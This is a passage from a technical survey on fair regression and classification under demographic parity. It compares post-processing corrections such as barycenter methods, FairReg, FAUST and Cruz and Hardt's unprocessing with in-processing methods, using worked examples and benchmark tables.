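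The proof does not rely on the predictor being group-blind, so the bound also holds for group-aware predictors and cannot measure the extra error that blindness causes. In the example, if outcomes have no noise, W2 is 2 and the bound on the root-mean-square error is 1. The group-aware predictor achieves this error, but any group-blind predictor has an error of at least √1.82 ≈ 1.35. The bound is also loose when the groups differ in size. If the six scores from the running example are the outcomes and group A is a tenth of the population, the bound is 1.1, while the barycenter formula gives an exact minimum of 3.3.

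A version of the bound for approximate parity and noisy outcomes subtracts the permitted gap and twice the sum of the two groups' noise errors from the distance. With a noise variance of 100 in the running example, it subtracts 40 from a distance of 11.1, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

Zhao also states informally that, without noise, parity increases error more for a group-aware predictor than for a group-blind one. The argument is that the label improves the unconstrained predictor, while under parity the same predictors are available with or without it. The second step fails in the example, because x₁ + x₂ − S is fair but requires the label. Parity there raises the error by 1 with the label and by at least 1.82 without it. The claim does hold when removing the label has already reduced accuracy. If outcomes are x + 1 in one group and x − 1 in the other, and x has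 the same distribution in both, the best group-blind predictor is x. It is already fair, so parity does not raise its mean squared error, which is 1 even without the constraint.

The same paper tests a group-blind neural network trained with a penalty on the W1 distance between the groups' internal representations. On law school data, averaged over five runs, a moderate penalty lowered the KS distance from 0.296 to 0.116 and the error from 0.034 to 0.030. The strongest penalty lowered the KS distance to 0.048 but raised the error to 0.035. Zhao suspects that the error fell with the moderate penalty because the method also limits the size of the network's weights, which reduces overfitting. The test included no post-processing method.

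### The best group-blind predictor

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, worked out what the best group-blind predictor looks like for two groups under squared loss. It depends on a person's features through only two numbers. One is η(x), the average outcome among people with those features. The other is

Δ(x) = P(group 1 | x)/p₁ − P(group 2 | x)/p₂

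which is positive if the features are more common in group 1 and negative if they are more common in group 2. If they are equally common in both, the prediction stays at η(x).

Parity only constrains the surpluses. Where group 1 is over-represented, its surplus has to receive the same prediction as an equal surplus of group 2 somewhere else. If we match a surplus of group 1 at (η₁, Δ₁) with a surplus of group 2 at (η₂, Δ₂), the best common prediction and the cost per unit of surplus are

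prediction = (|Δ₂| η₁ + |Δ₁| η₂) / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|)

cost = (η₁ − η₂)² / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|)

Correcting a surplus reduces accuracy more when Δ is small, because we cannot change the predictions for the surplus alone. We have to change them for everyone with the same features, and where the groups are nearly mixed, that means many people per unit of surplus. The predictions therefore change most for people whose features clearly reveal their group.

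In the example Δ(x) = 2 tanh(x₁). Take people with x₂ = 0 and x₁ equal to 2, 0.5, −0.5 or −2, with equal surpluses at each value. |Δ| is 1.93 at ±2 and 0.92 at ±0.5. The possible matchings are:

| Matching | Common predictions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with −2, and 0.5 with −0.5 | 0 and 0 | 4.69 |
| 2 with −0.5, and 0.5 with −2 | 0.31 and −0.31 | 4.38 |

Predicting x₂ amounts to using the first matching. The second has a lower excess risk, so x₂ is not the best group-blind predictor, and the minimum excess risk is below 2. But the second matching assigns a prediction of −0.31 to someone with a score of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.31 to someone with a score of −0.5. Both groups contain people with each of these scores, so this matching reverses their order within each group.

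Divol and Gaucher prove that if η is unfair and no features reveal the group with certainty, every fair group-blind predictor gives some people in the same group equal predictions despite different values of η, or reverses their order. If a fair predictor kept each group in strict order of η, each prediction would correspond to a single value of η. This correspondence would be the same in both groups because the same features occur in both. Equal distributions of predictions would then imply equal distributions of η, which contradicts the assumption that η is unfair. The group-aware correction avoids the problem because it can apply a different increasing function to each group.

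Unlike the group-aware optimum, this predictor has no explicit formula, and computing it requires solving the matching problem. A possible shortcut is to solve a fair classification problem at each threshold, then predict the highest threshold each person passes. The best group-blind classifier at threshold y accepts people with η(x) ≥ y + κΔ(x), with κ chosen to equalize the groups' acceptance rates. The shortcut works if nobody who fails a low threshold passes a higher one. Divol and Gaucher show that this condition can fail, and that thresholding the best fair regression is then suboptimal for some classification problem.

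### Correcting with unlabeled data

*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* offers a practical algorithm, later known as FairReg, that handles any number of groups and allows approximate parity. It works as follows:

1. Use labeled data to fit a model of η(x) and a classifier that estimates the probability of each group given the features.
2. Restrict predictions to a grid, as in the earlier recalibration method, and give each grid value an adjustment for each group, starting at zero.
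3. For a person with features x, compute the squared distance from η(x) to each grid value, and add or subtract the adjustments according to how strongly x points to each group.
4. Draw the prediction at random, with most of the probability on the values with the lowest totals.
5. Go through people one at a time and change the adjustments by gradient steps until every grid value is about equally common in every group.

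Step 5 needs only features, so the algorithm can learn from a stream of new people without storing their data. It starts from the most accurate predictions, which lose accuracy as they become fairer.

If η and the group probabilities are known, both the excess unfairness and the loss of accuracy relative to a benchmark shrink at a rate of about 1/√T for T people. The benchmark is the most accurate deterministic group-blind predictor under a KS limit half as large as the permitted tolerance. The fairness bound is looser when a group is small, because its leading term is proportional to √Σ(1 − p_s)/p_s, which is 1.4 for two equal groups and 3.0 if one of the two is a tenth of the population.

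In practice, η and the group probabilities are estimates. Errors in η reduce accuracy but do not affect the fairness bound, while errors in the group probabilities, divided by the groups' shares, add to the bound. Without the label, the fairness guarantee therefore depends on how accurately a classifier estimates the group. This is a disadvantage compared with the group-aware rank correction, whose guarantee holds for any base model.

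### Relaxed parity without the label

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, extended Divol and Gaucher's result to partial fairness. They minimize the excess risk plus λ times a distance between the predictions for the two groups' surpluses. With a squared W2 distance, each matched pair keeps a fraction

1 / (1 + λ(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|))

of its original gap. If the label is known and the groups are equal in size, |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| is 4 for every pair, so λ = 0.25 halves every gap, as in the earlier analysis of W2² penalties. Without the label the fraction varies. At the same λ, a pair at x₁ = 2 and −0.5 would keep 58% of its gap, and a pair at 0.5 and −0.5 would keep 68%. The matching may also change with λ, so mixing the two end predictors in fixed proportions no longer solves the problem in general.

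The W2 penalty is also at least as large as the squared W2 distance between the groups' predictions, because it doesn't include any reduction from moving the part of the population that the groups share. The two are equal when the features completely determine the group. The solution is therefore optimal for this penalty but may not be on the frontier between excess risk and W2.

Generali Lince and colleagues also solve the problem for total variation (TV). The resulting rule fully merges the two predictions in a matched pair if the pair's cost is at most λ, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. They call the W2 rule egalitarian because it moves everyone a little, and the TV rule sufficientarian because it brings as many people as possible to full parity but allows large gaps for the rest.

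FAUST starts from the same two fitted models as FairReg. It splits a sample by the sign of the estimated Δ, weights each person by the absolute value of Δ, and solves the matching problem. It then trains a random forest to predict the corrected values from η and Δ, so new people can get predictions without solving the matching problem again. FAUST takes seconds for about 10,000 people and was up to 28 times faster than FairReg. A proof of its convergence rate is left for future work.

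The experiments used law school grades and community crime rates, with race as the sensitive attribute, and Adult census data, where the task was to predict age and the attribute was sex. All methods shared a linear base model. FRAPPÉ, another group-blind method, adds a small neural network to the base prediction and trains it with a fairness penalty. The "guessed label" method predicts each person's group and applies the group-aware formula to the guess. The results at the strictest setting, averaged over 10 random splits and divided by the values for the uncorrected model, were:

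| Method | Law: error | Law: W2 | Crime: error | Crime: W2 | Adult: error | Adult: W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairReg | 1.06 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 0.23 |
| FRAPPÉ | 1.52 | 0.68 | 2.37 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| FAUST | 1.05 | 0.11 | 1.90 | 0.09 | 1.06 | 0.07 |
| Guessed label | 1.03 | 0.37 | 1.71 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| FAUST with the true label | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.64 | 0.13 | 1.01 | 0.06 |

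FAUST left less of the W2 gap than the other group-blind methods on all three datasets, with similar or lower error than FairReg. FAUST and FairReg were about equal on KS, which is unsurprising because FairReg equalizes the shares of people at each grid value and is not designed to reduce W2. On every dataset, parity increased the error more without the label than with it. On the crime data, the increase was 64% with the label and 90% without it. The experiments show that post-processing can work without the label, but they don't compare it with in-processing, because none of the methods trained the base model for fairness.

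Guessing the label left 85% of the W2 gap on the Adult data. The x₁ + x₂ example shows why. Guessing S from the sign of x₁ and subtracting the guess leaves 32% of the gap in averages, because 16% of the guesses are wrong. Subtracting the expected label, tanh(x₁), leaves 45%. Closing the gap requires multiplying the expected label by 1.82, which overcorrects for some people to make up for the uncertainty about others.

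Generali Lince and colleagues also added noise to each fitted model separately. Noise in the group probabilities made the predictions less fair but left the error almost unchanged, while noise in η increased the error but had little effect on fairness. Both results fit the bounds for FairReg. In a simulation with outcomes 2x₁ − x₂ plus noise, FAUST predicted nearly the same value for everyone when x₁ was only weakly related to the group. Most of the resulting loss of accuracy was unavoidable under exact parity, although they attribute the near-constant predictions to the lack of information about the group. By the argument used above for a gap of 0.2, any exactly fair group-blind predictor has an excess risk of at least about 4 in this simulation, and a constant predictor has 5.

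The methods differ in what they have to learn:

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs for a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware rank correction | f\*, the distribution of scores in each group, group shares | Features and label |
| Training with a penalty | The model itself, with labels for the penalty | Features |
| FairReg | η, group probabilities and shares, adjustments for each grid value | Features |
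| FAUST | η, group probabilities and shares, the matching, a final regression | Features |

The two post-processing methods have a practical advantage here: a developer could fit η and the group probabilities on separate datasets, because η does not involve the group and the group probabilities do not involve the outcome. For example, the developer could fit η on company records and the group probabilities on a survey that asks about race, provided that both datasets describe the same population.

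### Does the label come back by proxy?

Both post-processing methods estimate each person's group from their features and use the estimate to change the prediction. Divol and Gaucher say this indirectly implements disparate treatment. They add that predictions can then depend on features unrelated to the outcome, only because those features reveal the group.

We can see this by adding a third feature to the example, x₃ = S + independent noise, which has no effect on the outcome. It might be a hobby that is more common in one group. The predictor

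x₂ + (x₁ − x₃)/2

satisfies parity because S cancels out, and its excess risk is 1.5. Without x₃, no group-blind predictor could get below 1.82. The irrelevant feature therefore improves accuracy under parity, but two people with the same x₁ and x₂ now get different predictions because of their hobbies. A member of the −1 group who happens to have a hobby typical of the +1 group gets a lower prediction for it.

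Training for fairness doesn't avoid this. The best group-blind predictor is the same function however we find it, so a flexible model trained for parity will also learn to use x₃ if it has enough data, and the applicant with the unusual hobby will be affected in the same way. FairReg and FAUST run an explicit classifier for race or sex on every applicant, whereas a trained model contains the same information implicitly in its weights. This difference may matter in court or to a regulator.

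Leaving out x₃ would prevent this effect. The Commission's test for insurance, that a factor must be a true risk factor in its own right, would exclude x₃ and allow x₁. But x₁ both predicts the outcome and indicates the group. A group-blind model can reach parity only by giving x₁ less weight than its relation to the outcome justifies, or by using x₁ as evidence of the group.

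## What have the larger comparisons in classification found?

Theory leaves open which stage does better in practice, because the answer depends on how good the base model is. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the usual view that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off, since the model optimizes accuracy and fairness together. In the largest test of that view so far, a classification study called *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models and found that a simple correction of the most accurate one matched or beat all the others. They also worked out how to compare the stages fairly, which matters just as much in regression.

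### Correcting a classifier with thresholds

Cruz and Hardt used equalized odds as their criterion. For yes-or-no outcomes, a model satisfies it when all groups have the same acceptance rate among people with a positive outcome and the same acceptance rate among people with a negative outcome. Cruz and Hardt define a model's disparity as the largest difference in either rate between any two groups. It ranges from 0, where equalized odds holds exactly, to 1.

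The correction keeps the model's scores but gives each group its own acceptance threshold. Lowering a group's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate, so the possible pairs of rates form a curve. A developer can also reach points below the curve by choosing at random between thresholds. Exact equalized odds requires the same pair of rates in every group, so every group must be able to reach that pair. If the scores are less informative for one group, that group's curve is lower, and decisions for the other groups must be randomized to match it, which makes them less accurate.

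If the developer instead allows a disparity of r, the groups' rates may differ by up to r. The expected error is a weighted sum of these rates and the limits are linear, so a linear program finds the best solution, usually in a few seconds. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a disparity of 0.05 made randomization unnecessary.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Cruz and Hardt argue that many papers underrated post-processing because of two errors. Some compared methods built on different base models. Many also compared methods that allowed different amounts of disparity, since popular software could correct a model only to exact equalized odds, while models trained for fairness usually keep some disparity.

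Suppose a paper reported these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79% | 0.20 |
| Logistic regression with an exact correction | 76% | 0 |
| Boosted trees trained for fairness | 80% | 0.05 |

Boosted trees may predict better than logistic regression with or without a fairness constraint, so the four-point gain over the correction may not be due to the fairness training. The exact correction also had to remove the last 0.05 of disparity, which may account for much of its loss in accuracy. A fair test would apply the correction to equally good boosted trees and let them keep a disparity of 0.05 as well.

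### Unprocessing

An equally good unconstrained model is not always available, so Cruz and Hardt extract one from the fairness-trained model itself. They call this unprocessing, because it roughly reverses post-processing. The full procedure is:

1. Train all the models, with and without fairness methods, and keep their scores.
2. Unprocess each model: on validation data, choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, with no limit on disparity.
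3. Pick the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness.
4. Correct this model's scores with the linear program at every permitted disparity, in steps of 0.01, from zero up to the disparity it has after unprocessing.
5. On test data, compare the resulting curve with all the models as originally trained.

Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model. If 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have a positive outcome in every group, and likewise for other scores, then 0.5 is the most accurate threshold for every group. Training for fairness can shift one group's scores relative to another's, and separate thresholds undo that shift. On census income data, the fairness-trained models had similarly high accuracy and disparity to the ordinary models after unprocessing. Their scores therefore still contained most of the information needed for accurate predictions.

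With enough data, correcting a model's scores can hardly do worse than the model itself, because the model's own decision rule is one of the options. More surprisingly, one model chosen only for accuracy was enough at every level of disparity.

### What the 11,000 models showed

The study covered 20 combinations of methods. Four were ordinary models: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The others combined these with one of two pre-processing methods or one of two versions of the reductions method for classification, or used FairGBM, which builds fairness constraints into boosting. Cruz and Hardt trained each combination 50 times with randomly drawn settings, for a total of 1,000 models per task.

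Five of the six datasets came from the American Community Survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. Their tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. Cruz and Hardt ran each of these tasks with four racial groups and again with only the two largest. The sixth dataset, a medical survey of 49,075 people, brought the total to 11 experiments.

In every experiment, the corrected model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. The test favored post-processing's competitors in one respect, since the best of 1,000 models on the test data will have done well partly by luck. But the confidence intervals could hide small advantages of imposing fairness during training, especially on the medical data, where they were wide. In the experiments with two groups, the most accurate model on two of the five census tasks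 already had a disparity below 0.01, so there was almost nothing to correct.

The most accurate model used boosted trees on all five census datasets. In the experiments with four groups, this model was trained without a fairness method on two datasets. On the other three it used a fairness method, which was pre-processing twice and a version of the reductions method once. So fairness methods can still be useful during training, because they can improve the scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some do so because they use far more computation. A fairness method could also easily come first by chance, since 250 of the 300 boosted models on each dataset used one.

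The reductions method took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary boosting, while FairGBM and post-processing added little time. Models trained for fairness varied widely in how much disparity they removed, whereas post-processing let the developer set the level of disparity directly.

Cruz and Hardt explain their result with a theorem by Hardt and colleagues, which shows that correcting scores is close to optimal if the scores are close to the best possible under squared loss. Boosted trees probably come close on large tables of census data. Woodworth and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the base model discards information that a fair predictor needs, but this did not arise in the study. It might arise more often in small datasets, and the study did not cover images or text. The correction needs each person's group label at prediction time, and it produces yes-or-no decisions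 rather than numbers.

### The same distance at two stages

Jiang and colleagues made a smaller but more direct comparison in 2019, using W1 both during and after training. They compared both versions of their penalized logistic regression with an ordinary logistic regression corrected after training. The correction divides each group's scores into 100 quantile bins and moves each bin to the matching value of the barycenter.

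Their four tasks were to predict high incomes (the Adult data, with four groups by race and sex), credit risk (two age groups), whether bank customers would open a term deposit (five age groups), and whether a community has a high crime rate (eight groups by racial composition). The table gives percentages. The gap is the difference in pass rates, averaged over all thresholds and pairs of groups.

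| Dataset | Measure | No constraint | W1 penalty | Group-blind W1 penalty | W1 post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Error at threshold 0.5 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 23.0 | 17.4 |
| | Error averaged over thresholds | 19.8 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 21.4 |
| | Gap | 13.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Credit | Error at threshold 0.5 | 24.8 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 25.8 |
| | Error averaged over thresholds | 31.9 | 31.1 | 30.9 | 32.7 |
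| | Gap | 10.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Bank | Error at threshold 0.5 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| | Error averaged over thresholds | 13.8 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 14.4 |
| | Gap | 6.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Crime | Error at threshold 0.5 | 11.6 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 32.1 |
| | Error averaged over thresholds | 19.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 36.3 |
| | Gap | 27.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

One of the two penalties always had the smallest gap. On the Adult dataset, however, post-processing matched the group-aware penalty's gap and made fewer errors at the usual threshold of 0.5.

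The penalties' low gaps are less impressive than they look, because some probably come from classifiers that put every case in the larger class. Such a classifier has no disparity between groups but is useless for prediction. On the credit data, both penalties and a rival method had an error of exactly 30.6% and no disparity at the threshold of 0.5, probably because all three did this. The same probably happened on the crime data, where both penalties had an error of 31.3% and about 30% of communities count as high-crime by definition.

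The error averaged over thresholds doesn't reveal this problem. A random threshold between 0 and 1 misclassifies a person with score s with probability 1 − s if the outcome is positive and s if it is negative. The averaged error is therefore the mean absolute difference between score and outcome, and predicting the more likely outcome with certainty minimizes its expected value. On the bank data, giving everyone a score of 0 would produce an averaged error of about 11%, lower than that of any model in the table, and no gap.

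The comparison also relaxes fairness unequally across the two methods. Jiang and colleagues chose, from a grid of up to 432 combinations, the penalty settings that gave the smallest gap, but they ran post-processing at only one fixed setting. They therefore compared the fairest penalized models with a single post-processed model, rather than comparing the two methods' trade-off curves.

Post-processing did worst on the crime data, where it left a gap of 2.4 points compared with 0.1 for the penalty. The correction required estimating 100 quantiles for each of eight groups from only 1,495 training communities. The published algorithm also learns the correction from the base model's own training data. If the base model overfits, its scores on new data are distributed differently and the correction no longer fits. The algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues avoids this by learning the correction from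 a separate sample.

### Support from later studies

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, proved that for a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the frontier for yes-or-no decisions uses one threshold per group. For parity, this is because any other rule rejects someone while accepting a less promising person from the same group, and swapping the two would improve the result without changing the group's acceptance rate. For some other measures, the best rule for a group may accept only the people *below* a threshold, who are the least likely to succeed.

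The proof covers decision rules produced at any stage, so in-processing cannot improve on this frontier. Wilms and Heitz also compared post-processing with in-processing on the Adult data. They fitted a logistic regression to data on 5,000 people, leaving out the sensitive attribute, then tried 100 thresholds for each group and kept the undominated combinations. The resulting frontier was clearly better than that of PF-SMG, an in-processing algorithm that trains logistic models for accuracy and fairness together.

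Wilms and Heitz's thresholds use the group label and PF-SMG does not, but they argue that this does not explain the whole difference. Post-processing was already ahead at the most accurate point, where both groups have the same threshold, so the label gives no advantage. This suggests that PF-SMG produced a less accurate model, so the comparison again involves unequal base models. Wilms and Heitz also selected their frontier on the test data, although two thresholds cannot fit much noise in 40,222 people. At a lower disparity, PF-SMG's decisions resembled separate, somewhat blurred thresholds for the two groups, even without access to the label.

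Other researchers have moved a training penalty to the post-processing stage, as in FRAPPÉ, the method in the previous section that adds a small network to a fixed base model. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, instead average the base model with a simpler one, using weights that can depend on the person's features. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) moves adversarial training to the post-processing stage by learning an offset to a finished model's predictions. Its trade-off was nearly identical to that of adversarial training itself on the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS data, the last of which contains records of US defendants and whether they reoffended.

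Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, developed group-blind in-processing and post-processing methods and proved that both approach the same frontier as the data grow. The in-processing method trains with costs that depend on group and outcome. The post-processing method adjusts the predicted probabilities using a model that estimates each person's group. They also combined the two, training models until the disparity fell below a set level and then correcting the rest with post-processing. On two datasets, the combination usually performed between the two methods on their own, so using both brought little benefit.

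### Results that point the other way

The clearest contrary evidence comes from Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They compared FairBayes, which corrects a model with group thresholds, with two methods that train a new model for each level of fairness, EPO and FairBiNN. They also proposed their own method, GFB, which changes how the model is trained but uses the same correction as FairBayes. The fairness criterion was parity at one threshold. They measured each method by the area of the accuracy-fairness plot that its results match or beat, so higher is better:

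| Dataset | FairBayes | EPO | FairBiNN | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.816 |
| CelebA (photos) | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace (photos) | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.858 |

Post-processing beat both training methods on Adult and lost to both on COMPAS and UTKFace. The COMPAS result is weak evidence, because the standard deviations over five runs were 0.06 to 0.08, about as large as the differences. Cruz and Hardt also refused to use COMPAS because of errors in how its data were collected. FairBiNN's lead on UTKFace is about three standard deviations, and UTKFace consists of images, which Cruz and Hardt did not study. FairBayes did better than both training methods on all four datasets on a second measure, which penalizes methods for producing some poor models.

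GFB did better than FairBayes on every dataset, although the difference on Adult and COMPAS was within one standard deviation. It builds on a calculation of how much accuracy a developer gains by relaxing parity. Relaxing parity changes decisions only for people whose scores fall between the exact-parity threshold and the relaxed one. If someone in this range has a 70% chance of a positive outcome, accepting instead of rejecting them reduces the chance of an error from 70% to 30%, a gain of 0.4. The gain is larger for people closer to the parity threshold, so GFB trains the model's internal features to move people's scores toward that threshold. No transformation of the features can beat the best rule based on the original ones, so GFB's advantage must come from better estimates. This suggests that training can matter even when a correction is applied afterwards.

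Software benchmarks give mixed results. In *FairRF* (2026), reweighting the training data for logistic regression did best for parity, and post-processing a random forest did best for a criterion based on error rates. No method stood out for equal opportunity, which compares only people with a positive outcome. FairRF itself searches for models that do well on several goals. It often reached the frontier and did better than existing methods on two of the accuracy measures.

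Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared eight methods on artificial records generated under differential privacy, using four datasets, three kinds of model and 20 random seeds. Two post-processing methods were often on or near the frontier, while the reductions method kept its accuracy but removed less disparity. However, in the main experiments they tuned the post-processing methods on real data and trained the other methods only on the noisy artificial records. They also kept most settings near their defaults, so the reductions method's smaller effect on disparity may be partly due to how strictly it enforced fairness.

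Post-processing can also increase disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested one such method in eight evaluations, in areas such as criminal justice and farm lending. It reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the original difference in acceptance rates was above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where the difference was below 0.05. This is weak evidence because there are so few cases, but we would expect this pattern if the correction adds estimation noise, because the noise can exceed a small original difference.

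### What carries over to regression

The rules for a fair comparison of classifiers apply directly to regression, and unprocessing has a counterpart there. For a model trained with a Wasserstein penalty, it means fitting an increasing function from predictions to actual outcomes within each group. This restores the differences between groups that the penalty removed, while keeping the model's ranking of people within each group. If the restored predictions are more accurate than an ordinary model's, the penalty has improved the ranking, and the rank correction should start from the penalized model. If they are less accurate, it should start from the ordinary one.

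The size of the effects is less likely to carry over to regression. A classifier's accuracy depends only on whether its scores fall on the right side of a threshold, but in regression any error in a prediction reduces accuracy. The regression correction also requires estimating a whole curve for each group instead of one or two thresholds.

Correcting the gap between groups at a single threshold can increase the average gap across all thresholds. Jiang and colleagues tested a method that shifts each group's scores to achieve parity at a threshold of 0.5. On the bank data, it reduced the disparity at that threshold by 87% but raised the average gap over all thresholds from 6.1 to 10.6 points. On Adult, the average gap rose from 13.4 to 17.6 points. A method that does well in a classification benchmark may therefore fail to meet the definition of parity used in fair regression.

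The conflict between accuracy and fairness also depends on the fairness criterion. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so better scores can reduce the conflict. Under demographic parity, if the groups' values of f\* differ, the full loss in accuracy, U(f\*), remains even when f\* is estimated perfectly.

Finally, the usual regression datasets are much smaller. The smallest census task in Cruz and Hardt's study had about 600,000 rows, while two common regression benchmarks have about 2,000 (community crime) and 22,000 (law students). Cruz and Hardt suspect that the best model may be further from optimal on small datasets, where training for fairness would have the most room to help.

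## What have direct comparisons in regression found?

Regression comparisons are much smaller than Cruz and Hardt's study, and most of them report each method at a single level of fairness. The closest to a direct test compared a W2 penalty during training with a W2 correction afterwards, and the two performed almost equally well. How much we can learn from any of these comparisons depends on whether the methods started from equally good base models and left the same gap between groups.

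### The 2020 benchmark

Chzhen and colleagues tested their barycenter correction against five methods that impose fairness during training. They used five datasets:

- **Crime:** violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, which they split into two groups by the share of Black residents.
- **Law:** the grades of 20,649 US law students, white and non-white.
- **Youth:** grade averages from a US government survey of young people, with race as the sensitive attribute.
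- **School:** the final grades of 649 Portuguese secondary school students, by gender.
- **University:** the first-semester grades of 5,000 students at an unnamed university, by gender.

The base models were regularized linear regression, kernel regression and random forests of 1,000 trees. The competing methods were Berk et al.'s convex penalty, Oneto et al.'s linearized constraint, Pérez-Suay et al.'s kernel penalty, Agarwal et al.'s reductions method, and Raff et al.'s forest, which regularizes how the trees grow.

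They split each dataset at random 30 times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. To choose settings, they ran ten-fold cross-validation on the training data, shortlisted every setting with a mean squared error within 10% of the best, and took the one with the lowest KS distance. Each cell below gives the average test error, then the average KS distance:

| Method | Crime | Law | Youth | School | University |
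|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, uncorrected | 0.033 / 0.55 | 0.107 / 0.15 | 0.153 / 0.73 | 4.77 / 0.50 | 2.24 / 0.14 |
| Linear, Berk | 0.037 / 0.16 | 0.121 / 0.10 | 0.189 / 0.49 | 5.28 / 0.32 | 2.43 / 0.05 |
| Linear, Oneto | 0.037 / 0.14 | 0.112 / 0.07 | 0.156 / 0.50 | 5.02 / 0.23 | 2.44 / 0.05 |
| Linear, barycenter | 0.041 / 0.12 | 0.141 / 0.02 | 0.203 / 0.09 | 5.62 / 0.04 | 2.98 / 0.02 |
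| Kernel, uncorrected | 0.024 / 0.52 | 0.040 / 0.09 | 0.061 / 0.58 | 3.85 / 0.47 | 1.43 / 0.10 |
| Kernel, Oneto | 0.028 / 0.19 | 0.046 / 0.05 | 0.066 / 0.06 | 4.07 / 0.18 | 1.46 / 0.04 |
| Kernel, Pérez-Suay | 0.033 / 0.25 | 0.048 / 0.04 | 0.065 / 0.08 | 3.97 / 0.14 | 1.50 / 0.06 |
| Kernel, barycenter | 0.034 / 0.09 | 0.056 / 0.01 | 0.081 / 0.03 | 4.46 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 |
| Forest, uncorrected | 0.020 / 0.45 | 0.046 / 0.11 | 0.055 / 0.55 | 3.59 / 0.45 | 1.31 / 0.10 |
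| Forest, Raff | 0.030 / 0.21 | 0.058 / 0.06 | 0.066 / 0.08 | 4.28 / 0.09 | 1.38 / 0.02 |
| Forest, reductions | 0.029 / 0.13 | 0.050 / 0.04 | 0.065 / 0.07 | 3.87 / 0.07 | 1.40 / 0.02 |
| Forest, barycenter | 0.033 / 0.08 | 0.064 / 0.02 | 0.070 / 0.03 | 4.18 / 0.02 | 1.49 / 0.01 |

For every base model and dataset, the barycenter correction had the lowest KS distance of the fair methods. It also had the highest error in 14 of the 15 cases. In 30 pairings, it beat another method on both measures only once, against Raff's forest in the school data.

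The base model affected accuracy more than the fairness method did. On the youth data, the least accurate fair forest had an error of 0.070, less than half that of the most accurate fair linear model. On all five datasets, the three models ranked in the same order of accuracy before and after correction. This fits Fukuchi's theory-based advice to work on the ordinary regression and then correct it.

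### What the benchmark cannot settle

Chzhen and colleagues call their method the most effective at imposing fairness and point out that its relative loss in accuracy was much smaller than its relative gain in fairness. With linear models on the youth data, for example, its error was 30% higher than that of Oneto's method, but its KS distance was 82% lower.

A smaller percentage loss in accuracy than gain in fairness is weak evidence for a method, because a useless predictor can achieve it too. On the crime data, predicting the same value for every community gives a mean squared error of 0.055, according to Generali Lince and colleagues. Compared with the reductions method, this predictor has 90% more error and 100% less unfairness, as measured by KS.

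The larger problem is that the methods enforced fairness to different degrees. The barycenter correction always aimed at exact parity, while Oneto's method reduced KS on the youth data only from 0.73 to 0.50, with almost no loss of accuracy. The paper lists the settings tried for the base models but not how strictly the other methods were set to enforce fairness, so those methods might have reached a lower KS with different settings.

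To find out which method had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, Chzhen and colleagues would have needed a curve for each one. They would have had to retrain the competing methods at several fairness strengths and mix the original and corrected predictions in several proportions. They could then have compared errors at the same KS, such as 0.13 on the crime data.

We can roughly estimate the result from the table. For random forests on the crime data, exact correction added 0.013 to the error and the reductions method added 0.009, or 69% as much. By the frontier formula, a mixture with that error moves √0.69 ≈ 83% of the way to parity and keeps 17% of the W2 gap. If KS falls in proportion, from 0.45 to 0.08, the mixture has a KS of about 0.14, compared with 0.13 for the reductions method. The same calculation for the other datasets gives:

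| Dataset | Error of both methods | Share of W2 gap the mixture keeps | Estimated KS of the mixture | KS of the reductions method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.029 | 17% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Law | 0.050 | 53% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Youth | 0.065 | 18% | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| School | 3.87 | 31% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| University | 1.40 | 29% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

At equal error, the reductions method may have been about equally fair on the crime data and fairer on the rest. For linear models on the youth data, the estimate for the mixture is 0.57, against 0.50 for Oneto's method, so the 82% advantage disappears too. These estimates are rough because the formula is exact only when the base model equals f\*, and KS may not fall in proportion to the gap. The reductions method also limits KS directly, so it should do well on that measure, and the order might have been different if the benchmark had used W2.

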